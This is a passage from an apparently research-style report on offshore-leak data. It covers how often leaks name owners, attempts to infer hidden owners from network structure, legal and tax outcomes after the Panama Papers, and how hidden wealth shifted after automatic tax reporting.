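The Pandora figure exceeds 100 because a company can have several owners. It also makes the providers look more diligent in recording owners than they were, since ICIJ mainly published the entities whose ownership data it could extract, and BVI law had required providers to compile much of that data. The low figure for Offshore Leaks is surprising, because ICIJ describes the databases of Portcullis TrustNet and Commonwealth Trust as containing more ownership information than Mossack Fonseca's. Portcullis and Commonwealth may have entered many owners under other titles, such as shareholder, which Bingham's count leaves out.

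Some company formation agents never ask who owns the companies they set up. Sharman wrote in 2016 that ownership information was very unlikely to leak from some large British and American agents because they had none.

A breach rate alone therefore overstates an owner's risk. If the quality of a provider's records has no bearing on whether they leak, then:

chance that a leak names the owner = chance of a leak × share of owners named in the files

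In the earlier example, a provider had an 18% chance of a leak over 20 years. The chance that a leak names a particular owner over that period is about 5% if the provider's files name 30% of owners, roughly as Mossack Fonseca's did for active companies, and about 16% if they name 90%. A survival analysis should treat owners the files don't name as still hidden, unless someone traces them through an intermediary.

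### Inferring owners from the rest of a leak

If a file omits the owner, software might still be able to work out who it is from the addresses, directors and intermediaries around the company. Bingham tested this on the whole ICIJ database, which joins 814,344 entities, 771,315 officers (people or companies with a role in an entity), 25,629 intermediaries and 402,246 addresses through about 3.3 million links. The test had four steps:

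1. Remove all 84,172 known ownership links and keep everything else.
2. Pair each true owner with a decoy, another beneficial owner who has a similar number of remaining links.
3. Have a model score how closely each of the two is connected to the company in what remains.
4. Count how often the true owner scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The simplest model mainly looks for neighbours that the person and the company share. If *w* is a shared neighbour and *k* is the number of links *w* has, the main part of the score is:

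score = Σ 1 / log(*kw*), summed over every shared neighbour *w*

Under this formula, a shared address with three links counts nearly ten times as much as one with 37,000 links, roughly the number at the largest mass-registration address in the data.

| Owner's remaining links | Ownership links tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 32,614 | 0.559 |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 0.665 |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 0.748 |
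| 8–15 | 881 | 0.781 |
| 16–40 | 239 | 0.764 |
| 41 or more | 176 | 0.955 |

The model performs exactly at chance for the 20.6% of owners with no other link, and it does well only for a few highly connected owners. About 94% of the tests involve an owner with three links or fewer, and the average result across all tests is roughly 0.60.

Bingham proves that no model of this kind can do better for the isolated owners. If two people have no remaining links, swapping them leaves the graph unchanged, so any rule that uses only the graph's structure must give them the same score. If *n* people are interchangeable, the chance of ranking the true owner first is at most 1/*n*, or one in 10,000 when there are 10,000 of them. The investigator's task is therefore much harder than a coin flip between two candidates. A trained neural network also scored 0.500 for these owners.

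An owner's other links don't help identify them as the owner of a company if those links lead to addresses and intermediaries that served different companies. This was often the case in the Pandora data, where the result stayed at 0.500 even for owners with 16 to 40 links. So although the Pandora leak named the most owners, it was the worst one for inferring an owner who was not named.

Matching owners' names to other records added little information. Of the isolated owners, 94.6% had names found nowhere else in the database, and only 0.04% of owners' names matched a US sanctions list of 20,000 names.

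Some tests make software for identifying hidden owners look far better than it is. When Bingham chose the wrong candidates from people already connected to the company, the model's score rose from 0.577 to 0.989, because the model had simply learned to pick the candidate with no existing connection. A tax office considering a tool with a very high success rate should ask how its developer chose the wrong candidates.

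The leaked files named every owner in the test, so the study does not count unknown owners. Bingham hid the 84,172 ownership links to see whether the models could infer them from the surrounding structure. An investigator with the full leak has an easier task in one respect, because they also have emails and bank papers, which the models did not use. The real task is harder in another respect, because the true owner was always one of two candidates in the test, whereas an owner whom a provider never recorded may not be in the database at all.

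Bingham writes in a figure caption that four in five owners are isolated, but the paper's data give one in five. Bingham may have confused isolation, where the owner has no other links, with a weaker condition, where no chain of other links connects the owner to the company. The weaker condition holds for 76.2% of the owner-company pairs. Bingham also writes that the owners who matter most are "engineered to leave no recoverable trace". The data don't establish this, since an ordinary client with one company and no other role would look just as isolated.

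### The intermediaries that leaks do reveal

Intermediaries are much easier to find than owners because they appear in so many files. The busiest 1%, about 256 firms and people, account for 62.7% of the links between intermediaries and the entities they helped to set up. If a government could obtain their client lists, it might identify the owners of a large share of the companies in the database, including many the provider never recorded. But some intermediaries will have closed or destroyed old files, and others will be in countries that refuse to help. The concentration might also be different if other providers' files had leaked.

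Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Complex systems of secrecy*, studied how much clients from different countries depend on the same intermediaries. They linked 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States in the ICIJ data to 5,711 intermediaries. They then deleted each country's three busiest intermediaries one at a time and measured how well connected the network remained after each deletion. One measure compares the number of pairs of clients who can still reach each other through shared intermediaries with the number before any deletions.

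The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed after losing one or two intermediaries, while the American and Hong Kong networks changed little. Chang and colleagues conclude that sanctions on a few wealth managers could disrupt oligarchs' finances more than sanctions on the oligarchs themselves.

In the simulation, a collapse means that clients no longer share a chain of advisers. They may still keep their assets and remain unidentified, and a real client could hire a new adviser, which the simulation does not allow. Calling all these clients oligarchs is also an exaggeration, since they include 6,311 people from Russia alone and many offshore clients are merely well off.

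Clients had an average of only 1.036 links to intermediaries, so most appear to rely on one adviser. An investigator with that adviser's files could identify all of the adviser's clients. The true average is probably higher, because a client's other advisers may have worked with providers whose files never leaked.

Chang and colleagues also looked for 41 Russians whom Western governments had sanctioned by 1 March 2022, and found 26 of them in the database. Markom Management, a small London firm with 369 clients in the data, was connected to six of the 26. Appleby Services (Bermuda), with 72,316 clients, was connected to only two. The researchers report that firms with more sanctioned clients tended to have fewer clients overall, though they compared only 14 firms. The other 15 sanctioned Russians may have used providers whose files never leaked, or they may be the unidentified owners of companies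 in the database.

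## What happened to owners and their advisers after exposure

An owner identified by a leak may lose public office, money, freedom or the asset itself, or may lose nothing. These outcomes should be counted separately, because exposure ends the hidden period but may leave the owner in control of the asset. The Panama Papers have the best-documented aftermath of any provider leak. One prime minister resigned within days, while courts in Panama and Germany took eight to ten years to reach verdicts on people linked to Mossack Fonseca.

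### Tax recovered and tax identified

ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion as a direct result of the Panama Papers. The true total is probably higher, because many countries do not publish what they collect and several still have cases in court. Some governments, such as Berlin's, don't know how much they have recovered.

The $1.3 billion comes to about $6,000 for each of the 214,000 entities in the files, and even three times that would be modest for a leak of this size. North Rhine-Westphalia alone gained an estimated €576 million from the bank data it bought. A likely reason for the difference is that a bank's file gives a tax office a name and a balance, whereas Mossack Fonseca's files often lacked the owner's name.

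India's tax department told The Indian Express in early 2026 that it had brought 14,601 crore rupees of undisclosed offshore investments to tax (a crore is ten million). The Panama Papers accounted for 13,800 crore, or about $1.4 billion. According to ICIJ, officials have identified these sums in tax cases and notices but have yet to collect them. Owners may still defeat the claims, so the sums should not be added to the $1.3 billion already collected. Indian authorities had also filed 46 criminal complaints and carried out searches, seizures and surveys in 84 cases.

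### Politicians

Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Davíð Gunnlaugsson, resigned within days of publication because of nationwide protests over Wintris, not because of a legal finding. In 2017 he founded a new party and won a seat in parliament for it.

The leak linked the family of Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to offshore companies that owned flats in London. The Supreme Court removed him from office in July 2017, formally because he had not declared a salary that a Dubai company owed him. A year later an anti-corruption court sentenced him to ten years in prison and fined him $10.6 million over the flats.

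The Islamabad High Court overturned that 2018 conviction in November 2023, and in January 2024 the Supreme Court ended lifetime bans on politicians in Sharif's position. He was then free to stand in the February 2024 election. Transparency International's *Panama Papers*, a review of the decade since the leak, attributes the reversal to a 2023 Supreme Court decision, apparently merging the two rulings.

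Malta's authorities did much less at first. The leak confirmed that Konrad Mizzi, a government minister, and Keith Schembri, the prime minister's chief of staff, held companies in Panama and trusts in New Zealand. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia, who was killed by a car bomb in 2017, had already exposed them. The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation's *10 years after the Panama Papers, we need convictions* (2026) reports that the police commissioner saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime. The attorney general advised that it would be "highly intrusive" to seize the servers of Nexia BT, the firm that had set up the structures.

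Prosecutors brought the first charges in February 2025, against Mizzi, Schembri and five others, over a power station project. All seven pleaded not guilty, and there was no verdict by April 2026. The foundation is not neutral, because it campaigns for convictions, but its dates are enough to show that the delay was not due to difficulty identifying the owners, whose names had been public for nine years when the charges were brought.

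### Mossack Fonseca's staff and clients

Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018. ICIJ's anniversary article puts the closure within months of publication, but the second leak included documents from the firm dated as late as December 2017. Transparency International attributes the closure to global scrutiny and legal pressure. Many clients had left by then, so the firm was losing business well before the main trial of its founders.

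That trial took place in Panama in 2024, on charges of money laundering. The judge took more than two months to rule and then cleared 28 defendants, including one of the firm's founders, Jürgen Mossack, ICIJ reported. The other founder, Ramón Fonseca, had died that May. The judge ruled that investigators had not properly preserved the electronic evidence from the firm's servers, and that the remaining evidence did not prove guilt. The acquittals are therefore weak evidence about whether the leaked files were accurate. But prosecutors in the country where the firm had its headquarters could not use the largest provider leak of its time to win convictions.

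German prosecutors did better with a smaller case. Christoph Zollinger, a Swiss-Panamanian lawyer, had been one of the firm's three most senior employees, according to ICIJ, but left years before the leak. Germany issued an international warrant for him in 2020 and suspended it in 2024, when he came forward to face trial. The case concerned 50 offshore companies and an estimated €13 million in lost tax.

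In April 2026 the Cologne court gave a former co-owner of the Panama Papers law firm a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, with three years on probation, ICIJ's *Former co-owner of Panama Papers law firm convicted* reports. He had faced up to seven and a half years in prison. He admitted aiding and abetting tax evasion, and prosecutors dropped the charge of forming a criminal organisation. The court found that he and others had set up companies "in a factory-like manner". He waived his right to appeal, so the conviction is final, and he will go to prison only if he breaks the terms of his probation.

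At least one client received a harsher sentence. Harald Joachim von der Goltz, a former US resident, was the first person to plead guilty in the United States to crimes exposed by the Panama Papers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Former US resident pleads guilty to charges in Panama Papers case*. He had used a sham foundation and shell companies to hide foreign bank accounts from the IRS. LawFuel's *Panama Papers law firm helped US citizen avoid taxes through sham companies* reports that he and two associates falsely named his elderly mother as the sole beneficial owner because she lived in Guatemala and did not pay US tax. The false name delayed his exposure and later became part of the case against him. In 2020 a judge in New York sentenced him to four years in prison.

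### The Modigliani painting

The Panama Papers also helped the heirs of Oscar Stettiner, a Jewish art dealer who fled Paris in 1939. A Nazi-appointed administrator sold his stock, including Amedeo Modigliani's portrait *Seated Man with a Cane*. In 1946 a French court ordered the portrait's return, but the buyer had already taken it, and Stettiner died two years later without finding it.

A Panamanian company called International Art Center bought the Modigliani at Christie's in 1996 for $3.2 million, and the painting was later stored in a Swiss freeport. When Stettiner's grandson sued, lawyers for the Nahmads, a family of art dealers, denied that the family had the painting and said the company did. Mossack Fonseca's files showed that the Nahmads had controlled the company for more than 20 years, according to ICIJ's *Judge orders Nazi-looted Modigliani linked to Panama Papers be returned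 to heirs*.

The leak could not prove who had owned the painting before the war, so the estate relied on other records, such as the French judgment and evidence that Stettiner had lent the work to the Venice Biennale in 1930. In April 2026 a New York judge, Joel Cohen, ruled for the estate without a trial.

The defendants argued that the claim came too late. The court rejected this because Stettiner had tried to recover the painting after the war, others had misled his family about where it was, and nothing showed that a more thorough search would have found it. The defendants also could not show that the delay had harmed their case (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2026, *Court Awards Nazi-Looted Modigliani to Original Owner's Estate*).

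In June Cohen gave David Nahmad 30 days to hand the painting over to the estate. It is now worth an estimated $30 million (Goukassian, 2026, *Dealer David Nahmad given 30 days to return Nazi-looted Modigliani painting*). Nahmad's lawyers said they would appeal, because two witnesses remembered the looted picture as a smaller, darker portrait of a man without a cane. The estate's lawyer expected any appeal to fail but warned that it could take another five years.

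### From exposure to penalty

The table counts from the publication of the Panama Papers in April 2016.

| Case | Outcome | Time since publication | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunnlaugsson | Resigned, April 2016 | Days | Won a seat for a new party in 2017 |
| Sharif | Removed from office, July 2017 | 15 months | Supreme Court ended lifetime bans in 2024 |
| Sharif | Ten-year sentence, July 2018 | 27 months | High court overturned the conviction in 2023 |
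| Mossack Fonseca | Closed, 2018 | About 2 years | None |
| Von der Goltz | Four-year sentence, 2020 | More than 4 years | None known |
| Panamanian trial | 28 acquittals, June 2024 | 8 years | None known |
| Mizzi and Schembri | Charges, February 2025 | Nearly 9 years | No verdict by April 2026 |
| Zollinger | Suspended sentence, April 2026 | 10 years | None, since he waived his appeal |
| Modigliani painting | Order for its return, April 2026 | 10 years | Appeal announced |

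Political penalties came before criminal ones because voters and party colleagues could act without the evidence a court would require. Prosecutors had to gather that evidence, often from several countries, and sometimes had to wait until a suspect could be arrested.

Averaging only the finished cases would understate the time from exposure to outcome, because it would leave out the Maltese case and any investigation that has yet to produce a charge. The table also lists only prominent cases, so it can't show how long an ordinary owner waits for a tax bill.

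### Companies named in the leak

Two studies compare people or companies that appeared in the Panama Papers with similar ones that did not. *The Value of Offshore Secrets* (O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume, 2019) identified 338 listed companies as users of secret offshore entities and measured how their share prices moved.

A 2017 draft by O'Donovan and colleagues sets out the method. They started with 23,540 listed companies from 73 countries and searched the leaked data for the names of their subsidiaries and directors. They then looked at share returns around three dates: 3 April 2016, when the first stories appeared; 26 April, when ICIJ announced that it would publish a database; and 9 May, when the database went online. The return that a company earned above or below comparable companies in the same country and industry is its abnormal return. The loss for each company is:

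value lost = market value at the end of 2015 × abnormal return around the three dates

The companies lost 0.9% of their value relative to others, or $174 billion in total. That is about $500 million each, according to the researchers' summary for PRI, a network of investors. In the draft, 397 companies were connected to the leak, and they lost 0.7%, or $135 billion, so the total depends a good deal on which companies count as connected.

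The draft also found that the shares fell further at companies that paid unusually little tax and at those with subsidiaries in countries whose leaders appeared in the leak. They fell less at companies with weak oversight of managers, perhaps because investors expected the publicity to stop managers from taking money out through offshore entities. After the leak, the exposed companies' sales in countries with a reputation for corruption dropped by 5–6% compared with other companies' sales. This suggests that some of the exposed companies had paid bribes through hidden companies and then lost business.

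A 0.9% fall would be unremarkable for a single share, so the evidence is the average across hundreds of companies. But the falls were all measured over the same three dates, and other news that affected large international companies on those days could look like an effect of the leak. O'Donovan and colleagues checked for this by matching exposed companies with similar unexposed ones, and the result held. Shares also fell less at companies that had publicly known subsidiaries in tax havens but no link to the leak, so general alarm about tax havens is a weaker explanation.

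The $174 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, so it is not comparable with the $1.3 billion that governments recovered. It hurt shareholders who may have known nothing about the offshore entities. The figures imply that the average company was worth more than $50 billion, so the study provides little evidence about a private owner with one company in the British Virgin Islands.

### Colombians named in the leak

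Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha (2021), in *Enforcing Wealth Taxes in the Developing World*, studied private owners. Colombia taxes large fortunes, and in 2015 it began to let people disclose hidden wealth in return for a waiver of past tax bills. Londoño-Vélez matched ICIJ's data with the detailed tax filings of more than 1,200 Colombians, as ICIJ reported. The study then compared wealth-tax filers whose names were in the Panama Papers with filers whose names were not, before and after April 2016:

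effect of the leak = change among named filers − change among unnamed filers

This subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally. For instance, the penalty for disclosing rose from 10% in 2015 to 11.5% in 2016 and 13% in 2017, according to the online appendix by Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha. The rising penalty gave people a reason to disclose early, but the rates were the same for people in the leak and people outside it.

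The leak increased disclosures by about 830%, and disclosures of foreign assets by even more. Tax payments by the people it named more than doubled, according to ICTD's *Can wealth taxation work in developing countries*. The percentage increase in disclosures is so large partly because few people would have disclosed in a normal year, so the increase in tax is a more useful measure of what exposure cost.

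Some of the effect may be due to an agreement to exchange tax information, which Colombia and Panama announced three weeks after the leak. That news would have worried people with Panamanian companies more than other taxpayers. On the other hand, fear probably led some unnamed owners to disclose too, which would make the estimated effect too small.

Most of these people acted before prosecutors did. Colombia made tax evasion a crime only in December 2016, and the first indictments linked to the Panama Papers came in October 2017. The usual consequence for Colombians who were named may therefore have been a penalty and a higher tax bill, which a count of convictions would not include.

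### The Paradise and Pandora Papers

No country seems to have published outcomes that allow a fair comparison between the three leaks, though India comes closest. Subtracting the Panama Papers amount from India's total leaves about 800 crore rupees, or roughly $80 million, for the Pandora Papers and the other leaks that its tax department examined. The Panama Papers therefore account for about 95% of what India has identified.

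This gap doesn't mean that the later leaks exposed less wrongdoing, because Indian investigators have had five more years to work on the Panama files than on the Pandora files. Time explains less of the difference for the Paradise Papers, which were published only 19 months after the Panama Papers. But much of the Paradise Papers material came from company registries that often name no beneficial owner.

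The political effects also appear to have been weaker. The Paradise Papers linked Wilbur Ross, the US commerce secretary, to a shipping company with Russian customers, but he stayed in office until the administration ended in 2021. After the Pandora Papers, Chile's lower house voted to impeach President Sebastián Piñera over the sale of a mining project, but the Senate cleared him. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, narrowly lost an election days after the same leak, though it is hard to say whether the stories decided the result. Appleby, one of the service providers, survived its leak, unlike Mossack Fonseca.

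### Why many named owners lost nothing

Many owners had broken no law. David Cameron had sold his Blairmore shares six years before the Panama Papers and received no penalty. Owners who had declared their companies lost privacy and perhaps suffered some embarrassment.

Others may have escaped because the authorities found out too late. American prosecutors generally have six years to charge someone with tax evasion, although the IRS can claim unpaid tax on a fraudulent return at any time. Most of the entities in the Panama Papers were already inactive when the files leaked. An owner who evaded tax through a company until 2005 and then closed it could probably no longer have been charged in the United States by 2016, but could still have been billed for the tax. Authorities have even less time to act when they leave data unread, as British officials may have done with the offshore files they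 received before 2013.

A leaked file can also be enough to convince a reporter but not a court. It may show that a person had power of attorney over a company but not whether the company earned any taxable income. Denmark dropped many HSBC cases for lack of further proof, and the Panamanian judge rejected evidence because of how investigators had handled it.

Enforcement, like the evidence, varied. Transparency International notes that the agencies analysing suspicious payments lack money and access to information, particularly in poorer countries, and that cross-border cases face delays and legal barriers. In Malta, the police did not act even though they had names and the scandal was public. An owner's chance of being penalised therefore depends heavily on which country has a claim and whether its officials want to pursue it.

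Nobody appears to have measured what share of the owners named in leaks were penalized. A tax authority could measure this by randomly sampling the residents named in a leak, including those it never investigated, and recording after ten years who had paid tax, faced charges or lost an asset.

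## How hidden wealth moved after leaks and automatic tax reporting

Most leaked records date from before 2017, when tax authorities began to exchange bank data under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). A breach rate or hidden period estimated from those records applies to the future only if owners still keep similar assets with similar record holders. But many owners have closed or declared their accounts, changed providers or bought property, and economists have measured several of these reactions.

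### Deposits and share prices after the LGT leak

Johannesen and Stolper tested whether news of the LGT leak in February 2008 drove money out of tax havens. They used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on foreigners' bank deposits in 15 havens, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, and 23 other banking centres. Because the centres differ greatly in size, they turned each one's deposits into an index:

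deposit index = deposits in the quarter / deposits at the end of 2007 × 100

Before the leak, deposits by households and firms grew at about the same pace in havens and elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2008, they kept growing strongly outside the havens but hardly grew inside them, a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Some owners probably withdrew money from the havens, while others held back money they would otherwise have deposited there, so the gap doesn't mean that a tenth of the deposits left.

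A financial crisis was under way, so fear of bank failures might also explain the gap. As a placebo test, Johannesen and Stolper looked at deposits between banks, which should not show the same effect because banks make them for reasons unrelated to tax evasion. These deposits grew slightly faster in havens than elsewhere that quarter, so a general loss of confidence in haven banks is an unlikely explanation. The main government campaigns against havens also came later.

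For the later leaks, they estimated this equation:

change in index = constant + quarter effect + β × haven + δ × (haven × leak) + error

The quarter effects remove changes common to all centres, and β lets havens grow at their own average rate. δ is the extra change in havens during a quarter with a leak. It was about −12 for LGT and about −2.5 for later leaks. The confidence interval for later leaks reached down to about −5, and that estimate is also uncertain because some of these leaks coincided with new treaties and prosecutions.

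Publicity does not explain the difference, since Google searches on the subject were about as frequent around the later leaks as around the first. Johannesen and Stolper argue instead that most owners had never considered the risk of a leak before 2008, and that later leaks changed their view of that risk much less.

Share prices support this account. The table shows how much Swiss banks' shares moved over the first four trading days of the LGT news, beyond what the European market's movements would predict.

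| Swiss banks | Abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 38 banks later linked to US tax evasion | −2.2% |
| The same group, weighted by market value | About −3% |
| Eight of them that the US investigated | −6.1% |
| 30 of them that came forward under the Swiss Bank Program | −1.2% |
| Banks with no known link to tax evasion | +0.1% |

After the 12 later news events, the average loss was 0.7% by the third day and 0.4% by the fifth.

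The weighted fall of 3% was worth about $27 billion. Johannesen and Stolper checked whether this was consistent with the deposit figures. Suppose foreigners permanently withdrew a tenth of their wealth from Switzerland, or about $270 billion, and the banks had earned 0.5% a year on it. They would lose $1.35 billion a year, which at a discount rate of 5% is worth:

$1.35 billion / 0.05 = $27 billion

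The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the profit margin and discount rate are assumptions. Deposits also make up only about a quarter of the financial wealth in havens, and owners of shares and bonds may have reacted differently.

The only large reaction came at the start of the series of leaks. Breach rates from after 2008 therefore cover owners who already knew that a bank's files could leak, most of whom stayed.

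### Clients who changed providers

About 500 former Mossack Fonseca companies from the British Virgin Islands appear in the Pandora Papers, fewer than 2% of those the firm had active there in 2016. The rest may have closed or moved to agents whose files have not leaked.

Owners who changed provider faced stricter record-keeping rules than in the 1990s. The new firm in the BVI had to report the owner to the authorities under the 2017 law, and ICIJ notes that Panama required its law firms to identify and verify the ultimate owner. The new provider's file could therefore name an owner who was missing from the old provider's file.

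New Zealand also tightened its rules on trusts with foreign settlors after the Panama Papers. Over the following years, the number of registered foreign trusts fell by 75%, according to ICIJ. The drop shows that most users did not want a New Zealand trust under the new rules, but not whether they declared the assets, took them home or moved them to another country.

### How automatic reporting works

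Before the CRS, a tax authority that wanted foreign bank data generally had to ask about a particular taxpayer and explain its suspicions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, designed the CRS in 2014 to remove the need for suspicion. It has four steps:

1. A bank or other financial institution identifies accounts that belong to residents of other participating countries, including accounts in the name of certain companies.
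2. Once a year, it reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority.
3. That authority sends the report to the owner's home country.
4. The home authority matches the report to a taxpayer and can compare it with the tax return.

*From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 tax administrations participating in automatic reporting in 2025. The Isle of Man, one of the first to join, had to send its reports on 2016 accounts by the end of September 2017. An account opened there in January 2016 could therefore stay hidden from the owner's home tax office for about 21 months, even if every step worked.

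Reports under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) go only to tax authorities, and the rules largely restrict their use to tax purposes. The CRS can therefore end secrecy from the tax office but leave wealth hidden from everyone else, including spouses, creditors and reporters.

The standard covers bank accounts, investment accounts and some insurance products. It leaves out real estate and, in its original form, crypto-assets. Banks also do not have to name the owners of companies that count as active businesses.

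Many poorer countries receive no data, because a country normally has to supply data to get it and some cannot meet the technical and legal requirements. The United States has not joined the exchange and runs its own system, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), through which it receives more data than it gives. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, note that American banks do not have to identify the beneficial owners behind company accounts. A 2021 law required American companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, but ICIJ reports that work on the database has stalled.

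Godar and Vergara estimated how much of each region's offshore financial wealth lies outside any automatic exchange.

| Owners' region | Share outside automatic exchange |
|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | 48% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 26% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24% |
| South Asia | 12% |
| Europe, Central Asia and North America | Close to 0% |

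The table counts wealth as covered if an agreement exists, even if no useful report arrives. This matters most for Latin Americans, who keep about 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. If that money remains largely secret, the covered share of their wealth drops from 76% to 44%.

### What tax offices receive

Parrinello summarises data from 16 countries, which show that individuals hold 97% of reported accounts in their own names. But the 3% held in the names of companies and other entities contain 48% of the reported wealth. Tax authorities that shared figures could match 82–96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer. Banks are also supposed to report the owners of certain investment-holding companies, but the authorities in Denmark and Britain could find the true owners of only about 60% of these companies.

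In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin (2025) used leaked files from an Isle of Man bank to check reporting from the inside. The files covered about 4,500 customers and more than 37,000 accounts between 2007 and 2019. In 2018, the bank had no duty to report 81% of the wealth that belonged to residents of participating countries. That duty fell on other firms, such as investment advisers and trust managers, and the customers may have controlled some of these firms.

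Foreign tax authorities received reports on about half of the remaining 19%, so the bank's own reports covered roughly a tenth of these customers' wealth. The other firms may have reported much of the rest, but this can't be checked in the bank's files. Bomare and Collin also caution that the bank may have had information missing from the leak or read ambiguous rules differently. For people with accounts in their own names, reporting was nearly complete.

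Some customers left before reporting began. Companies whose owners lived in a country that had just agreed to exchange data were about 10% more likely than others to close their accounts. Individuals reacted later, and those at greater risk of being reported were about 3% more likely to close an account three months before a reporting period started. The leaked files still contained the closed accounts, so an investigator with access to the bank's archive could find people who never appeared in a report.

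Enforcement in the haven seems to have a large effect on how much money owners bring home. Parrinello cites cross-country research in which strong enforcement raised that amount by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect.

### Deposits in the United States and property in Britain

In *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) used bank data from late 2014 to late 2017 to compare havens and non-havens that adopted the CRS. They found that deposits in the havens fell by about $45 billion, or 11.5%, and that foreigners' deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. Bomare and Collin list several other studies, including Menkhoff and Miethe (2019), that found that financial wealth in havens fell after automatic exchange.

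The American increase is larger than the fall in the havens, so at least some of it must have come from elsewhere. The figures are also only country totals, with no record of individual transfers between accounts. They are consistent with money moving to a place outside the CRS, but the amount that moved for secrecy could be well below $55 billion.

Property gives investigators better evidence, because a land registry records each purchase. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will we ever be able to track offshore wealth?*, studied purchases by foreign companies in England and Wales. The registry names the company but not the person behind it, so they used the Panama Papers and other leaks to see which countries' residents used each haven. Some havens mainly served people from countries that were joining the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). For 14 years, purchases through those havens followed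 the same trend as purchases through other havens, but they rose sharply once the CRS was introduced.

Bomare and Le Guern Herry also used the leaks to identify the ultimate owner in almost 4% of purchases. In that group, owners from countries participating in the CRS increased their buying more than others did, and a large share of the buyers were British residents. They estimated the shift at £16–19 billion between 2013 and 2016, and inferred that 24–27% of the money that left havens because of the CRS went into property worldwide. They had to estimate most of the prices, since the registry gave one for only 36% of purchases.

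*Avoiding Transparency through Offshore Real Estate* (Bomare and Le Guern Herry, 2025), a later version of their paper, again finds that owners replaced financial assets with property. Parrinello gives the updated amount as about $45 billion, or 9% of the money that left havens. The new percentage covers only British property, so it does not contradict the earlier 24–27%. But the amount is well above the earlier £19 billion (about $30 billion at the time). Together, the new amount and percentage imply that about $500 billion left the havens, more than ten times the fall in deposits that Casi and colleagues measured. Deposits are only part of offshore wealth, but the estimates differ so much that the size of the shift is much less certain than its direction.

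Britain has since begun requiring foreign companies that own property to disclose who controls them. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found in *The End of Londongrad?* that the reform reduced anonymous investment and that buyers did not clearly switch to suspicious British companies instead. Some owners still kept their names off the register because the government had not fully implemented it. According to Transparency International, many other large property markets have no comparable register.

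### The extension to crypto-assets

The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework extends automatic tax reporting to crypto exchanges and wallet providers. These firms will have to report their users' identities and transactions to the local tax authority, which will pass the data to the users' home countries. By January 2026, 75 countries had committed to the framework, and 50 had committed to a separate agreement on real estate.

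Parrinello expects both systems to take effect in 2027 and the first exchanges to follow in 2028, if countries pass the necessary laws. On that timetable, tax offices cannot yet use either to find an owner. The property agreement is also weaker than the CRS because countries will share only information that is already readily available to them.

Hidden wealth may plausibly have moved into crypto-assets in response to the CRS, but nobody seems to have measured how much. Parrinello cites evidence of a shift into property but none for crypto.

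### How much offshore wealth is still untaxed

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001-2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that households held about $13 trillion in foreign financial centres in 2023, and that the total has stayed near 10% of world GDP for two decades. Switzerland's share fell from almost half before the 2008 financial crisis to 22% in 2023, while the share in Asian centres rose from 19% in 2001 to 37%. A breach rate from Swiss banks therefore describes a much smaller part of the market than it once did.

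Owners now declare far more of their offshore wealth. Before automatic tax reporting, 90–95% of it went unreported. Oxfam's *Panama Paper stat* (2026) estimates that $3.55 trillion of offshore wealth was untaxed in 2024 (range about $2.0–4.9 trillion). That is 27% of the $13 trillion held offshore (range about 15–38%).

Oxfam assumed that untaxed offshore wealth was the same share of world GDP in 2024 as in 2022, which was 3.2% in the central case. The share had been falling slowly, which would make the estimate too high, but Oxfam thinks the true figure is nearer the top of the range. A more serious weakness is that the scenarios behind the estimate extrapolate from Denmark, which has an unusually capable tax administration.

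The Danish evidence is strong. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues estimate that automatic tax reporting closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap, mostly because owners brought money home. Faye and colleagues, citing the same research, report that 17% of Danish residents' foreign financial wealth is still hidden from the tax authorities.

Other countries have done less well. Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026), in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, compared South African tax returns with reports on more than a million foreign accounts. When exchange began, the foreign financial income that taxpayers declared doubled to about $400 million a year, but foreign banks were reporting about $800 million. Failing to declare such income raised the chance of an audit correction by only about one percentage point. The tax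 authority had these owners' names, so they were exposed in the sense used here, but most had little reason to fear a penalty.

Coverage also varies between countries. In *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, Boas, Collin and colleagues compared reported wealth with independent estimates of offshore wealth. Among the countries with the most detailed data, reports covered between 38% and 93% of the estimated amount. Report quality had improved substantially in recent years.

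### Rarer hiding or better hiding

These findings could mean that since 2008 hiding money has become rarer and riskier, or that the best-hidden wealth has moved to places that leaks and tax reports do not cover.

The evidence that hiding became rarer is stronger for wealth as a whole. Even at the top of Oxfam's range, the untaxed share is less than half of what it was before automatic exchange. The measured moves into American deposits and British property were tens of billions of dollars each, far less than the multi-trillion-dollar fall in undeclared wealth. Many owners started to comply, as others had done through voluntary disclosure after Germany bought bank data.

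But the owners who remain hidden are probably harder to find than those who came forward. Reporting works best on accounts in a person's own name and worst on companies, which hold almost half of the reported wealth. Most measurements also leave out owners whom no bank report or leak has identified, so the best-hidden wealth could be larger than the studies suggest.

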